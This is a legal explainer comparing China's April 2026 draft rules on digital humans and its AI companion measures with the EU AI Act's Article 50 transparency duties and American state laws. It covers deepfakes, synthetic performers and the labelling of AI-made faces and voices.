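# China's 2026 digital human rules compared with Western laws on AI companions and deepfakes

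## What are digital humans, AI companions and deepfakes, and which laws cover them?

Digital humans, AI companions and deepfakes are three ways software can imitate a person. A digital human is a computer-generated figure that looks human. An AI companion is a program that keeps up a social or emotional relationship with its user. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that it falsely appears authentic.

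China, the European Union (EU) and the United States all regulate parts of this field but divide it differently. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published draft rules on digital humans (the April draft) on 3 April 2026. A week later, the CAC and four other government bodies issued final rules on AI companions (the Companion Measures). The EU relies mainly on one general AI law. Some American states have laws on companion chatbots, and Congress has legislated on one kind of deepfake.

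### Three everyday examples

Digital humans are computer-made figures, such as the presenters in some Chinese shopping livestreams. A lawyer's guide for retailers, 黄's *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, lists livestream selling, marketing clips and customer service as their main uses in retail. The April draft, as translated in CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), defines a digital human as a virtual image in a non-physical world that relies on computer graphics, image processing or AI. Under this definition, the image is driven by a real person or by computation, simulates human appearance, and has traits such as a voice, behaviour, the ability to interact, or a personality.

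Under that definition, a digital human must have a human appearance, so a voice or a chat window alone does not qualify. AI is optional, so an animated figure that reproduces a performer's movements through motion capture also counts.

Conversely, a virtual partner that exists only as text messages has no face, but the Companion Measures can still cover it. Article 2, translated in full into Japanese in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers AI services to the public in China that imitate a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication in sustained emotional interaction, whether through text, images, audio or video. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research fall outside the rules as long as they involve no sustained emotional interaction. A homework tutor that also becomes a child's confidant could therefore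 lose the exemption.

The third example is an advertisement in which a famous actor's voice recommends a tonic that the actor has never heard of. This is a deepfake, made by cloning the voice from recordings. Chinese regulation has mostly used a wider category, "deep synthesis". Article 23 of the CAC's deep synthesis provisions (国家互联网信息办公室, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022) defines this as the use of generative algorithms to make text, speech, music, faces, other images or digital characters. The definition doesn't require that anyone could mistake the result for the real thing, so an obviously artificial cartoon dragon can be deep synthesis without being a deepfake. Whether people could make that mistake does affect which labels the provider must add.

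A small change to a product can put it in another category. If the text-only partner is given a face and a voice, it becomes a digital human as well as a companion. If the face and voice belong to a singer who never agreed to their use, and the app passes the figure off as the singer, it is also a deepfake. The sales avatar may remain only a digital human if the shop models it on its own presenter, with consent and a clear label, and doesn't design it to befriend customers.

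To deal with this overlap, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, advise companies in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* to check whether a product offers sustained emotional interaction, whether it meets users under a recognisable image or identity, and whether it acts in physical space. In their example, a care robot with a lifelike face, made for old people, meets all three conditions, so its maker has to follow several sets of rules at once.

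### Three harms

The laws respond to three different injuries, and a remedy for one may do little for another.

One risk is that people are deceived about what they are dealing with. A shopper may mistake an avatar for a human being, or may know it is artificial but still wrongly believe that a particular celebrity has endorsed it. Labels address the first mistake directly but help less with the second, since an avatar labelled as artificial can still seem to have a real person's endorsement.

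Another harm is copying a person's face or voice without permission, which injures that person whether or not the audience is fooled. A few photographs or a short recording can be enough to make a convincing digital replica (a computer-made likeness of an identifiable person), according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). The law usually responds by requiring consent. In April 2024, in what Xinhua describes as China's first case on AI-generated voices, the Beijing Internet Court held that recreating someone's identifiable voice without permission can infringe that person's rights.

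The last is dependence, in which a user may withdraw from other people or follow harmful suggestions. This can happen even when the user knows that the partner on the screen is a program and the program resembles no real person. The Chinese authorities named emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users as risks that earlier rules did not fully address, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). In the United States, the concern grew out of suicides among underage users, which *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026) describes as the source of intense public controversy. The remedies for dependence regulate the design of the service. They limit what it may do for minors, require it to respond to a user in crisis, and ban it from encouraging attachment.

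It is unclear how much a human appearance worsens dependence. 段 and colleagues argue that text and voice services often invite more emotional projection because users imagine what the product leaves out. They also argue that a realistic face can deepen attachment when it belongs to a celebrity or a dead relative. Both claims are plausible, but 段 and colleagues offer no data for either. The first would explain why the Companion Measures apply to services with no visible figure.

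### Kinds of legal instrument

A CAC draft for comment is not legally binding. After the comment period closes, the regulator may issue, change or abandon the text. Drafts often become law, though. The CAC published its deep synthesis draft in January 2022 (translated in Creemers, 2022, *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*). The final version appeared that November and took effect on 10 January 2023. The companion rules went from draft to final text faster, in about three and a half months.

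The December 2025 draft of these rules covered services that imitate human personality and engage in "emotional interaction". *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026) suggested that this phrase might need further clarification. The final text added the word "sustained" and the list of exempt services. A company that had planned around the draft would have misjudged who was covered, so it makes sense to treat the wording of the April draft as provisional.

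A Chinese departmental measure is binding once in force. One or more ministries or agencies issue it by numbered order. Three bodies issued the deep synthesis provisions as Order No. 12, and five issued the Companion Measures as Order No. 21. Such measures rank below laws passed by the national legislature and the State Council's administrative regulations, and are based on both. 贾 and 龙 note that China has no dedicated AI statute, so regulators rely on general legislation such as the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. A company can therefore breach both a higher-ranking law and a departmental measure with the same conduct.

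People in China have some protection for their faces and voices whatever happens to the April draft. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines that prohibit using AI to create or distribute a recognisable replica of another person without their consent. Courts use these guidelines to decide disputes, but the guidelines do not create the filing, labelling and inspection duties that a regulator's measure can impose.

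The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own version. The relevant transparency duties are in Article 50, chiefly telling people that they are dealing with a machine and disclosing deepfakes. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally.

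In the United States, a state law binds only those under that state's jurisdiction, though a company with customers nationwide may find it simpler to follow the strictest state's law everywhere. A federal law applies nationwide and can override state law, which is called preemption. There is no comprehensive federal AI law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, covers only intimate images published without the consent of the people shown, including AI-made images. It makes publishing them a crime and requires platforms to remove them on request.

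### How the Chinese rules built up

China has regulated these technologies one at a time. The deep synthesis provisions, which took effect in January 2023, cover synthetic faces, voices and text. The generative AI measures followed in August 2023 and cover public services that produce text, images, audio or video. Since September 2025, separate labelling measures have required visible notices on AI-made content and hidden marks in file metadata (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). The CAC published its companion draft on 27 December 2025, the April draft on 3 April 2026 and the final Companion Measures on 10 April. The later rules add to the earlier ones, and Latham & Watkins stress that a companion service must still meet its existing duties on labelling, training data and algorithm filing (registering certain algorithms with the CAC).

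### Two Chinese texts from the same month

The April draft and the Companion Measures are easy to confuse because they came out seven days apart and both concern machines that behave like people. The April draft governs who a figure appears to be, while the Companion Measures govern sustained emotional interaction, whatever the service looks like. 段 and colleagues also distinguish them this way. They write that the Companion Measures deal with how an algorithm interacts with people, and that the April draft deals with the identity under which it appears and the risk that users will mistake it for a particular person.

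The Companion Measures have been in force since 15 July 2026. Comments on the April draft closed on 6 May, but in early August 陈, a law professor at Nankai University, was still urging the authorities to bring it into effect soon (*构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, 2026).

A third source of confusion is that the companion rules were also a draft until 10 April. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026), dated 1 April, describes the companion draft of the previous December. A reader who sees "China's draft AI rules" in an article from that spring has to check which draft the phrase refers to.

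The Companion Measures are a closer match for American companion laws than the April draft is. Like the Measures, California's SB 243 covers systems that can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations and excludes bots used only for customer service. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the draft of the Companion Measures with the laws of New York and California. It finds that the American laws intervene mainly to prevent extremes such as self-harm and leave the rest to the user's choice, while the Chinese approach tries to shape the relationship itself. Comparing the April draft with SB 243 would miss that contrast, because the April draft is chiefly about identity and likeness. It is better compared with Article 50 of the AI Act and the Western laws on digital replicas.

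The two Chinese texts partly overlap. The April draft includes some provisions to prevent addiction and protect minors, and the Companion Measures require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. A visible virtual partner that talks would fall under both if the draft became law as written. The table therefore lists the main harm each instrument addresses, and a secondary one where it matters.

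| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Harm addressed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Deep synthesis provisions | Deception; taking of a likeness | In force since 10 January 2023 |
| China | Generative AI measures | Harmful or unlawful AI output in general | In force since 15 August 2023 |
| China | Labelling measures | Deception | In force since September 2025 |
| China | Companion Measures | Dependence; also deception | In force since 15 July 2026 |
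| China | April draft on digital humans | Deception about identity; taking of a likeness | Draft; comments closed 6 May 2026; still a draft in early August |
| China | Supreme People's Court guidelines | Taking of a likeness; also false claims made with AI | Issued 7 September 2026 |
| European Union | AI Act, Article 50 | Deception | EU regulation; the Act's general application date is 2 August 2026 |
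| California | SB 243 on companion chatbots | Dependence and self-harm; also deception | State statute, passed in 2025 |
| New York | Companion law, passed with the state budget | Dependence and self-harm; also deception | State statute, in force |
| United States | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Taking of a likeness, in intimate images | Federal act, signed in May 2025 |

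## What would China's April 2026 draft require, and is it in force?

The April draft has no legal force. The CAC stopped taking comments on 6 May 2026, and no final version had appeared by early December. The draft has 27 articles in five chapters, according to the state radio channel Voice of China (2026) in *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务*. The chapters cover, in order, general provisions, the protection of rights, service standards, inspection and liability, and supplementary provisions, including definitions. Most of what companies would have to do is in the second and third chapters.

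### Who and what the draft covers

The draft would apply to organisations and individuals that use digital humans to provide internet information services to the public in China, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. Coverage appears to depend on the audience's location, not the company's. On that reading, a Korean agency that runs a virtual singer for fans in Shanghai would have to comply, while a Hangzhou studio that makes avatars only for viewers in Brazil would not. An avatar that trains a company's own staff would probably also fall outside the draft, since staff are not the public.

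The definition doesn't depend on AI, so it covers a streamer who wears a motion-capture suit and speaks every word but appears on screen as an animated woman. This fits the draft's concern with identity, because a person using an avatar can mislead an audience as easily as a language model can.

A digital human also does not have to look real. 黄's guide for retailers treats cartoon figures, mostly original brand characters, as one type of digital human. A cartoon shop assistant would therefore qualify, though a talking object presumably would not. According to the guide, the greatest legal risk comes from a three-dimensional, interactive figure that has a real person's likeness and a live performer behind it.

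CGTN (2026), China's English-language state broadcaster, lists entertainment, livestreaming, customer service and education among the uses the draft covers. It also reports that the draft is based on legislation including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the regulations protecting minors online.

黄 explains that under Article 3, a digital human used in medicine, tourism, education, broadcasting or gaming must also meet the rules of that industry. For example, a hospital must still follow the rules on medical advice when an avatar gives it.

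### Four parties and their duties

A single shopping livestream can involve all four kinds of party in the draft. The company that supplies the speech synthesis or motion capture is a technical supporter. The company that builds the avatar and offers it as a service is the service provider. The shop that sells through the avatar is a service user, and the app that carries the stream, such as Douyin, is a distribution platform.

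黄 distinguishes service users, who make or publish content through an avatar, from the shoppers and fans who watch it. In retail, the service user is usually the brand, but it can also be a dealer, a marketing firm or an agency that manages influencers. A brand that lets customers create their own avatars in its app may become a provider and need a telecoms licence.

| Party | Role in a shopping livestream | Main duties under the draft |
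|---|---|---|
| Technical supporter | Supplies speech synthesis, motion capture or the underlying model | Algorithm filing, if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Service provider | Builds the avatar and offers it as a service | Labelling; lawful use of data; risk monitoring, content review and logs; a complaints channel; contracts with supporters and users; action against illegal use; algorithm filing on the same condition |
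| Service user | Sells through the avatar | Labelling; lawful use of data; risk monitoring, content review and logs |
| Distribution platform | Carries the stream | Labelling; checking content and blocking violations |

CTILS counts only three regulated parties, probably because of how the draft defines its terms. CTILS lists the supporter, the provider and the user as defined terms, while distribution platforms appear in the article on labelling.

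Chinese scholars have paid most attention to the service user. Yu Xun, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, told Voice of China that responsibility for complex technology used to rest mainly with a few large platforms and providers. AI tools are now so easy to use that ordinary people can create and publish a digital human. Yu considers the draft's specific user duties on data, publishing and labelling an important innovation. Yu said they turn the user from a consumer of technology into someone who shares responsibility for it.

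The 2022 deep synthesis provisions already define technical supporters, providers and users in almost the same words as the April draft. But they place most operating duties on the provider, and a user mainly has to avoid illegal uses. Under the April draft, a shop using an avatar would itself have to monitor risks, review content and keep logs. 段 and colleagues describe the user's duties to disclose the avatar's identity, review content and respond to emergencies as equal to the provider's.

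陈, the Nankai University law professor, sees this as a remedy for the common practice of running a misleading promotion through an avatar and then blaming someone else. 陈 sums up the principle as "whoever actually controls it bears final responsibility". This rule is useful when a shop writes the script and the provider only rents out the avatar. It is harder to apply when the avatar generates its own answers using the provider's model and the shop's product information. If that avatar invents a health benefit, both companies had some control over the result, and equal duties don't settle how to divide the blame between them.

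### Prohibited uses

Articles 11, 12 and 18 contain the main restrictions on content and conduct, according to 黄. Nobody may use a digital human service to make or spread "illegal and harmful information", a standard term in Chinese internet regulation that carries a long list of political restrictions. The CAC's general rules on online content, in force since March 2020, class material as illegal if it endangers national security, subverts state power or undermines national unity. They also prohibit distorting or mocking the deeds of "heroes and martyrs", people whom the state honours for their service or sacrifice, which would clearly cover an avatar that played a revolutionary martyr to advertise liquor.

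These restrictions protect the state and its official history, and they apply whether or not an avatar deceives viewers, copies a living person without permission or makes users dependent. A clearly labelled, wholly fictional presenter could break them by delivering a political monologue. The same words would already be illegal in a blog post, but the draft would add an express duty to look for such content, and that duty would extend to the shop or individual behind the avatar.

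The 2020 rules treat "harmful" material as separate from illegal material and less serious. In the April draft, it includes sexual innuendo, gore and incitement to discrimination. The draft requires companies to take measures to prevent and resist such content. An outright ban would be simpler to apply, because a company that must "resist" innuendo has to decide for itself how much is acceptable, for example from a virtual dancer.

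The commercial prohibitions cover false promotion, malicious inducement to spend, and telecoms fraud. They would change little in substance. Mondaq notes that Chinese law already forbids false or manipulative promotion, and infers that a false advertisement by a virtual human will be treated like any other.

黄 argues that a digital salesperson's poor technical quality can itself become a legal problem for a retailer. If an avatar's lips don't match its words or its replies lag, shoppers may misjudge whether the claims about a product are true. The guide therefore advises buyers to test lip-sync accuracy, response speed and how often the avatar handles interruptions correctly before accepting a system from a supplier. This is a lawyer's caution about consumer law in general, and the guide cites no court decision to support it.

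A more specific ban covers using digital humans to get past identity checks. Many online services ask customers to show their face or speak a phrase before opening an account. A sufficiently good avatar of another person could pass such a check and let its user operate under a false identity. Liu Xiaochun, who directs an internet law centre at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Voice of China that the draft addresses both evading face and voice recognition and registering illicit accounts. A label would not prevent either act, because neither needs an audience.

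The draft bans virtual partners and relatives for under-18s, along with digital human services that induce minors to overspend or adopt a religion. It also bars material that could lead them to copy dangerous acts, develop extreme emotions or pick up bad habits. The ban on religious inducement is another restriction that comes from Chinese political priorities and has little to do with the technology.

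### Running a service from day to day

Article 15 contains most of the routine duties. Providers and service users must have systems for monitoring security risks, giving early warning, responding to emergencies and warning people about addictive use. They must also manage the "orientation" of content, a Chinese media policy term for its political and moral direction. CTILS reports that providers must combine automated tools with human review, employ technology and staff in proportion to the size of their operations, and keep logs. Under Article 23, according to 黄, companies must give regulators the help they need during inspections, and inspectors would probably ask for the logs.

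A provider that discovers illegal activity can escalate its response, from verifying the customer's identity again to issuing a warning, restricting certain functions or ending the service. If the risk is significant, CTILS explains, the provider must immediately suspend or terminate the service, deregister the digital human and eliminate the effects. The last two steps go further than deleting a video. Deregistration, for example, would remove a virtual presenter that a company may have spent months building an audience around.

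Providers must also set up convenient channels for public complaints and reports, handle these promptly and give feedback. If an avatar keeps up an emotional relationship with its users, the Companion Measures already require the provider, regardless of the April draft, to identify users in danger and intervene, for instance when someone shows signs of self-harm.

The data rules would apply to both providers and service users, as Digital Policy Alert notes. Article 14 would require them to use data only for specific purposes, obtain it from lawful sources and guard against leaks and misuse. For a shop, 黄 counts this data as including the scans used to model a real presenter, viewers' comments, voice messages and membership profiles, and the texts used to train the avatar's sales talk. Modelling a real person would also require that person's separate consent.

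The draft requires providers to sign agreements with both their technical supporters and their service users, covering content security and the collection, use and storage of data. 黄 recommends that a retailer's contract also state who applies the "digital human" label, who takes an avatar offline in an emergency and who pays if a supplier loses a required licence. Such a contract would let the retailer recover money from a supplier, but the retailer would still have its own duties to the regulator.

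### Algorithm filing and security assessment

Article 21 requires providers to file their algorithms if their services can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Technical supporters must follow the same procedure. 黄 warns that local CAC offices interpret the public opinion and mobilisation condition broadly, so a retailer's supplier may have to file even if its service only sells shampoo.

The procedure already exists under China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. Within ten working days of launching its service, a company must enter details in the CAC's filing system, including the type of algorithm, the field in which it is used and a self-assessment report. If the documents are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to register the filing and publish its number. The company must report later changes within ten working days and cancel the filing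 within 20 working days of closing the service. Because the filing is due after launch, the procedure does not require prior approval, but the regulator still learns what the algorithm is for and who is responsible for it.

Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* lists security assessments as another requirement. 段 and colleagues describe the filing and assessment clauses as links to the existing system. They also point to separate ethics rules that ten government departments issued on 2 April 2026, a day before the CAC released its draft. Under those rules, some AI projects need a review by outside experts, arranged by the authorities, after the company's own ethics review. These include systems able to mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes, a category that 段 and colleagues think could cover large-scale virtual presenters and AI opinion leaders.

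A company can skip the expert review if another filing or approval procedure already makes compliance with ethics requirements a condition. A start-up with one popular virtual presenter could still face an algorithm filing, a security assessment, an ethics review and a separate filing for its language model.

### Clauses that promote the industry

The draft also encourages companies and public bodies to use digital humans. Tang (2026) reported in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* that the CAC wants to foster the "healthy development and standardized application" of these services. GMT8 Press' *The National Internet Information Office seeks opinions* describes clauses that encourage their use in various fields and promote demonstration projects, provided the technology remains safe and controllable. According to 陈, the draft also supports research, university-industry cooperation,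 and trials in government and public services. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* adds that the draft supports industry self-regulation.

These clauses fit a policy that predates the draft. China's national plan for the digital economy and the industry ministry's three-year plan for the "metaverse" both support digital humans, as do local policies in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. 陈 expects the technology to spread from entertainment into finance and medicine, and eventually into farming and manufacturing.

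The draft's requirements carry much more legal weight than its provisions encouraging the industry. A company can be penalized for failing to keep logs, but a clause that "encourages" demonstration projects doesn't entitle it to anything specific. The practical value of that clause will depend on whether ministries and local governments follow it with money or contracts. Other parts of the Chinese state are paying to expand the industry that the CAC is regulating, so it would be wrong to see the draft as an attempt to suppress digital humans.

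### Objections and proposed changes

CTILS broadly supports the draft but objects that it sets the same standard for large and small platforms. Large platforms already have automated and human review because earlier rules required it, while a small one might have to build both. CTILS's suggested model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which places the heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

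The draft partly addresses this objection by requiring staff and technology in proportion to the size of the business. A small provider could employ fewer reviewers, but it would still need a monitoring system, some human review, logs and a complaints channel, which have a minimum cost however few customers it has. The objection is therefore reasonable, though "one size fits all" is an overstatement.

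陈 would grade the rules by use instead of size. High-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and financial trading would need a licence and constant auditing. For entertainment and basic customer service, regulators would mostly give guidance and check afterwards. A three-person start-up with a diagnostic avatar would therefore get light treatment under a size test but strict treatment under 陈's. 陈's approach follows the possible harm more closely, while CTILS's takes more account of what a company can afford. The CAC could combine them. It already uses size in the Companion Measures, where reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users triggers a security assessment.

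陈 praises the draft for giving each party its own precise responsibilities, but CTILS finds that the duties remain broadly similar despite the different names. Article 15 supports CTILS on providers and service users, since it gives both the same list of duties. The definition of a service user includes individuals, so on a literal reading, someone who posts comic sketches through an avatar would need an emergency response system. CTILS suggests lighter duties for personal creative projects, and different ones for technical suppliers that never deal with the public.

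The hardest legal problem concerns the Civil Code's existing procedure for complaints about infringing material online. The complainant sends the platform a notice with preliminary evidence. The platform forwards the notice to whoever posted the material and takes necessary measures, such as removing the material or blocking access to it. The poster can reply with evidence that they did nothing wrong. The platform forwards this reply to the complainant and must lift the measures if the complainant does not sue or go to the authorities within a reasonable time.

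The April draft would add a faster procedure alongside the Civil Code's. Suppose a singer complains that a shop's avatar copies her voice, and the shop answers that it hired another performer who sounds similar. Under the Civil Code, the shop could reply and might get its material restored. Under the draft, the provider might decide that the complaint reveals a significant risk, suspend the service at once and deregister the avatar. CTILS warns that the overlap could unintentionally widen platforms' liability, and asks for explicit guidance on how the two procedures interact. Without that guidance, a cautious provider has an incentive to remove material first, because the regulator could penalize a delay, while a wrongful removal mainly hurts the customer.

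CTILS also proposes introducing the rules in stages and reviewing whether they work. 陈 asks for detailed lists of responsibilities and penalty standards. 陈 also wants developers to build protections such as fraud warnings and limits for minors into their products by default. These defaults would make compliance more automatic, but would also move decisions about acceptable speech and behaviour into software that users can't easily question.

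### Where the draft stands

There is little public information about the draft after the consultation. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation around the world, listed it as "processing consultation" from 6 May 2026. Chen's appeal for its early adoption, dated 5 August, is the latest firm evidence that the CAC had not yet adopted it.

Eight months without a final text would not be unusual, since the deep synthesis provisions took about ten. The delay therefore does not suggest that the CAC has abandoned the proposal, and it does not show whether officials have accepted any of the criticisms.

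The draft rules are not yet law, though some Chinese legal writing can give the impression that they already apply. 黄's guide calls them "new rules" in its title and presents their articles as requirements, but it also identifies the text as a draft for comment. Much of its advice concerns these proposed duties, which makes sense for a retailer signing a contract that may outlast the consultation.

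Other duties in the draft already bind companies because they come from older legislation. These include the bans on illegal content and false advertising, the duty to label AI-made material, and the requirement for consent to use sensitive personal information. The service user's separate duty to monitor, review and keep logs will apply only if the CAC adopts the draft, as will the rule on deregistering a digital human. Companies may then have little time to prepare. The Companion Measures took effect just over three months after publication.

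## When must an artificial face or voice be labelled?

China and the EU require labels on many AI-made faces and voices, and New York requires them in some advertisements. The laws differ on who attaches the label, what it says and how long it stays up. China's April draft would require the notice to stay on screen for as long as the digital human does.

### China's "digital human" notice

Article 13 of the April draft would apply from the moment a digital human service starts. As 黄 explains in the guide for retailers, the service provider, the service user and the distribution platform would all have to show a prominent notice containing the characters 数字人 ("digital human"). The notice would have to stay in the same area as the figure throughout. A line in the product description or an announcement at the start of a stream would not be enough. According to Mondaq's article for advertisers,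 fine print will probably not be enough either.

All three parties have the same duty, and Article 13 does not divide the work between them. One on-screen notice would presumably satisfy the duty for all three. The avatar's software is the natural place to add it, because the notice then appears in any app that carries the stream. If the notice is missing, the shop probably can't escape responsibility by blaming the software company.

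The required wording describes only what viewers see, so they can't tell from it whether a machine or a person is speaking. An avatar run by a language model would carry the same notice as one controlled by a hidden actor.

Article 13 also keeps the labels that China has required since September 2025 on AI-made text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that records that AI made the content and identifies the provider. A mandatory national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the technical details. On video, for example, the text of the visible label must be at least 5% as tall as the shorter side of the picture and stay on screen for at least two seconds.

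The labelling measures require a notice in a video's opening frame and near the player, while notices in the middle or at the end are optional. This works better for a short clip than for a three-hour shopping stream, which many viewers join halfway through. China's rules on livestream e-commerce, in force since February 2026, already require sellers who use an AI-generated presenter to keep telling viewers that it is AI-generated. Article 13 would extend this requirement for continuous notice to digital humans that sell nothing, such as a museum guide or a virtual singer.

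The labelling measures also require platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if they find one, to tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the file has no hidden label but the uploader declares that AI made it, the platform describes it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform has only detected traces of AI, it describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

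The measures also let a provider supply a file without the visible label if the customer asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. A film studio could use this option to put the disclosure in its credits. 黄's account of Article 13 mentions no similar option for digital humans.

Article 13 does not cover a synthetic voice without a body, but the labelling measures do. A podcast read by such a voice needs either a spoken notice or a short rhythmic signal. The national standard uses the Morse code for "AI" as that signal.

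### The EU's Article 50, paragraph by paragraph

The EU's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published two weeks earlier, explain them with dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

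**Article 50(1)** requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the interaction. A greeting, a banner or a spoken sentence can do this, but a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough. Calling the system an "assistant" is too vague because a human can be an assistant too. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks.

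The provider can skip the notice if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are dealing with a machine. According to the European Commission, this exception applies only when such a person would have almost no doubt. It covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, where nobody else could be playing. A realistic avatar in virtual reality needs a notice, particularly if children or elderly people may meet it. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough for the exception to apply, because people who know about chatbots can still fail to recognise one.

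**Article 50(2)** requires the provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a way that software can read, for example with an invisible watermark. The provider must also make available a means of detecting the mark, which an ordinary viewer won't notice without checking.

Tools for standard editing, such as correcting spelling or brightening a photograph, are exempt from marking, but tools that replace a face are not. The guidelines also allow live content to go unmarked if marking is not technically feasible, nobody records or redistributes the content, and the audience knows that AI is producing it.

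Article 50(3) covers systems that use people's faces or bodies to infer their emotions or sort them into categories. It matters for a digital human only if the figure also observes its audience. If a shop's avatar used customers' webcams to infer their moods, the shop would have to tell them, assuming that other EU law allowed the practice.

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. To count as a deepfake under the Act, content must seem genuine and resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events". The European Commission considers it enough that the person could plausibly exist, and it expressly includes realistic AI-generated avatars. On an ordinary reading, however, "existing persons" would exclude a presenter whose face belongs to nobody.

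This interpretation brings most photorealistic AI avatars under the deepfake rule. It fits the law's purpose, since an invented customer praising a product can mislead shoppers as easily as an imitation of a real one. But it leaves the word "existing" with very little effect, and a court might not accept it.

The deployer's label must be visible or audible without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark does not satisfy this requirement. Article 50(4) also requires a label on AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

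If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The guidelines give a film with a digitally de-aged actor as an example. This lighter duty doesn't apply to a video in the style of a teleshopping channel, with simulated people recommending a product, or to a synthetic influencer who simply demonstrates a sponsored product.

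Several parties that China's April draft would bind have no labelling duty under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act. A platform that only carries other people's content is not a deployer, though the European Commission encourages it to keep the labels on that content. A company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer either if it leaves decisions about AI to the agency. Private individuals are also exempt when they act for purely personal reasons, even if they post a deepfake on social media. The Chinese draft would bind the platform and could bind an individual who publishes through an avatar.

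Under Article 50(5), people must receive the information clearly and no later than their first interaction or exposure. This applies to each new viewer separately. The guidelines add that an opening notice is not enough if viewers can be expected to miss the beginning, and that the deployer should then repeat it later where possible. For a livestream, this comes close to China's constant label. A Berlin shop could repeat the notice every few minutes, but a permanent one would be simpler.

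### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. In Article 50, it delayed only the requirement for machine-readable marks. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

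That extension has expired, so all the duties described above now apply. It covered only older systems, and people still had to be told that an older chatbot was a machine.

Deployers never have to add an Article 50 label to deepfakes they generated before 2 August 2026, although the European Commission encourages them to do so. A sales clip made in July can therefore still run in Berlin without a label in September. However, an AI-written article on a matter of public interest needs a label if its publisher releases it after 2 August, even if the AI wrote it earlier.

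### The code of practice

Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), although this is not conclusive proof that they have met their duties. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories have kept their commitments, while companies that don't sign should expect more requests for information and will have to justify their own methods.

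The code generally calls for providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A single layer can easily be lost. Metadata can disappear when someone converts a file, and the code describes how a person can film a screen with another camera, which produces a copy without the original's metadata. A watermark in the picture itself is more likely to survive.

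Deployers can use an optional EU icon or an equivalent label. Philip Lee, an Irish law firm, describes one icon for content generated entirely by AI and another for human-made content partly modified by AI. The first would apply to a wholly synthetic presenter, and the second to a real photograph with a politician's face swapped in. The Chinese notice does not distinguish between the two types of content.

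### American disclosure rules

American labelling duties come mainly from state laws, each aimed at a narrower problem. New York's synthetic performer law requires a business that produces or creates an advertisement to disclose conspicuously that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer, if the business actually knows this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026 as part of section 396-b of the General Business Law.

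New York's statute defines a synthetic performer as a digital figure made with generative AI or "a software algorithm". The figure must be intended to give the impression of a human performance and must not be recognisable as any identifiable real performer. A typical example is an invented model in a clothing advertisement. A copy of a famous actress does not qualify, because viewers can recognise her. The law on likenesses protects her instead, but it mainly concerns permission. The statute therefore requires a label for the invented model but not for the copy of the actress, while Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires one for both.

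The statute doesn't prescribe any wording or minimum duration for the notice. It exempts audio-only advertisements, such as radio spots, and AI that only translates a human performer's speech. It also exempts an advertisement for a film, series or video game if the advertisement uses the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does. Whoever makes the advertisement must include the notice, and the newspaper, broadcaster or website that carries it is not liable.

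California's AI Transparency Act applies to any company that makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. The company must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that the system makes. This disclosure identifies the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual file. The company must also provide a free detection tool and offer users a visible label.

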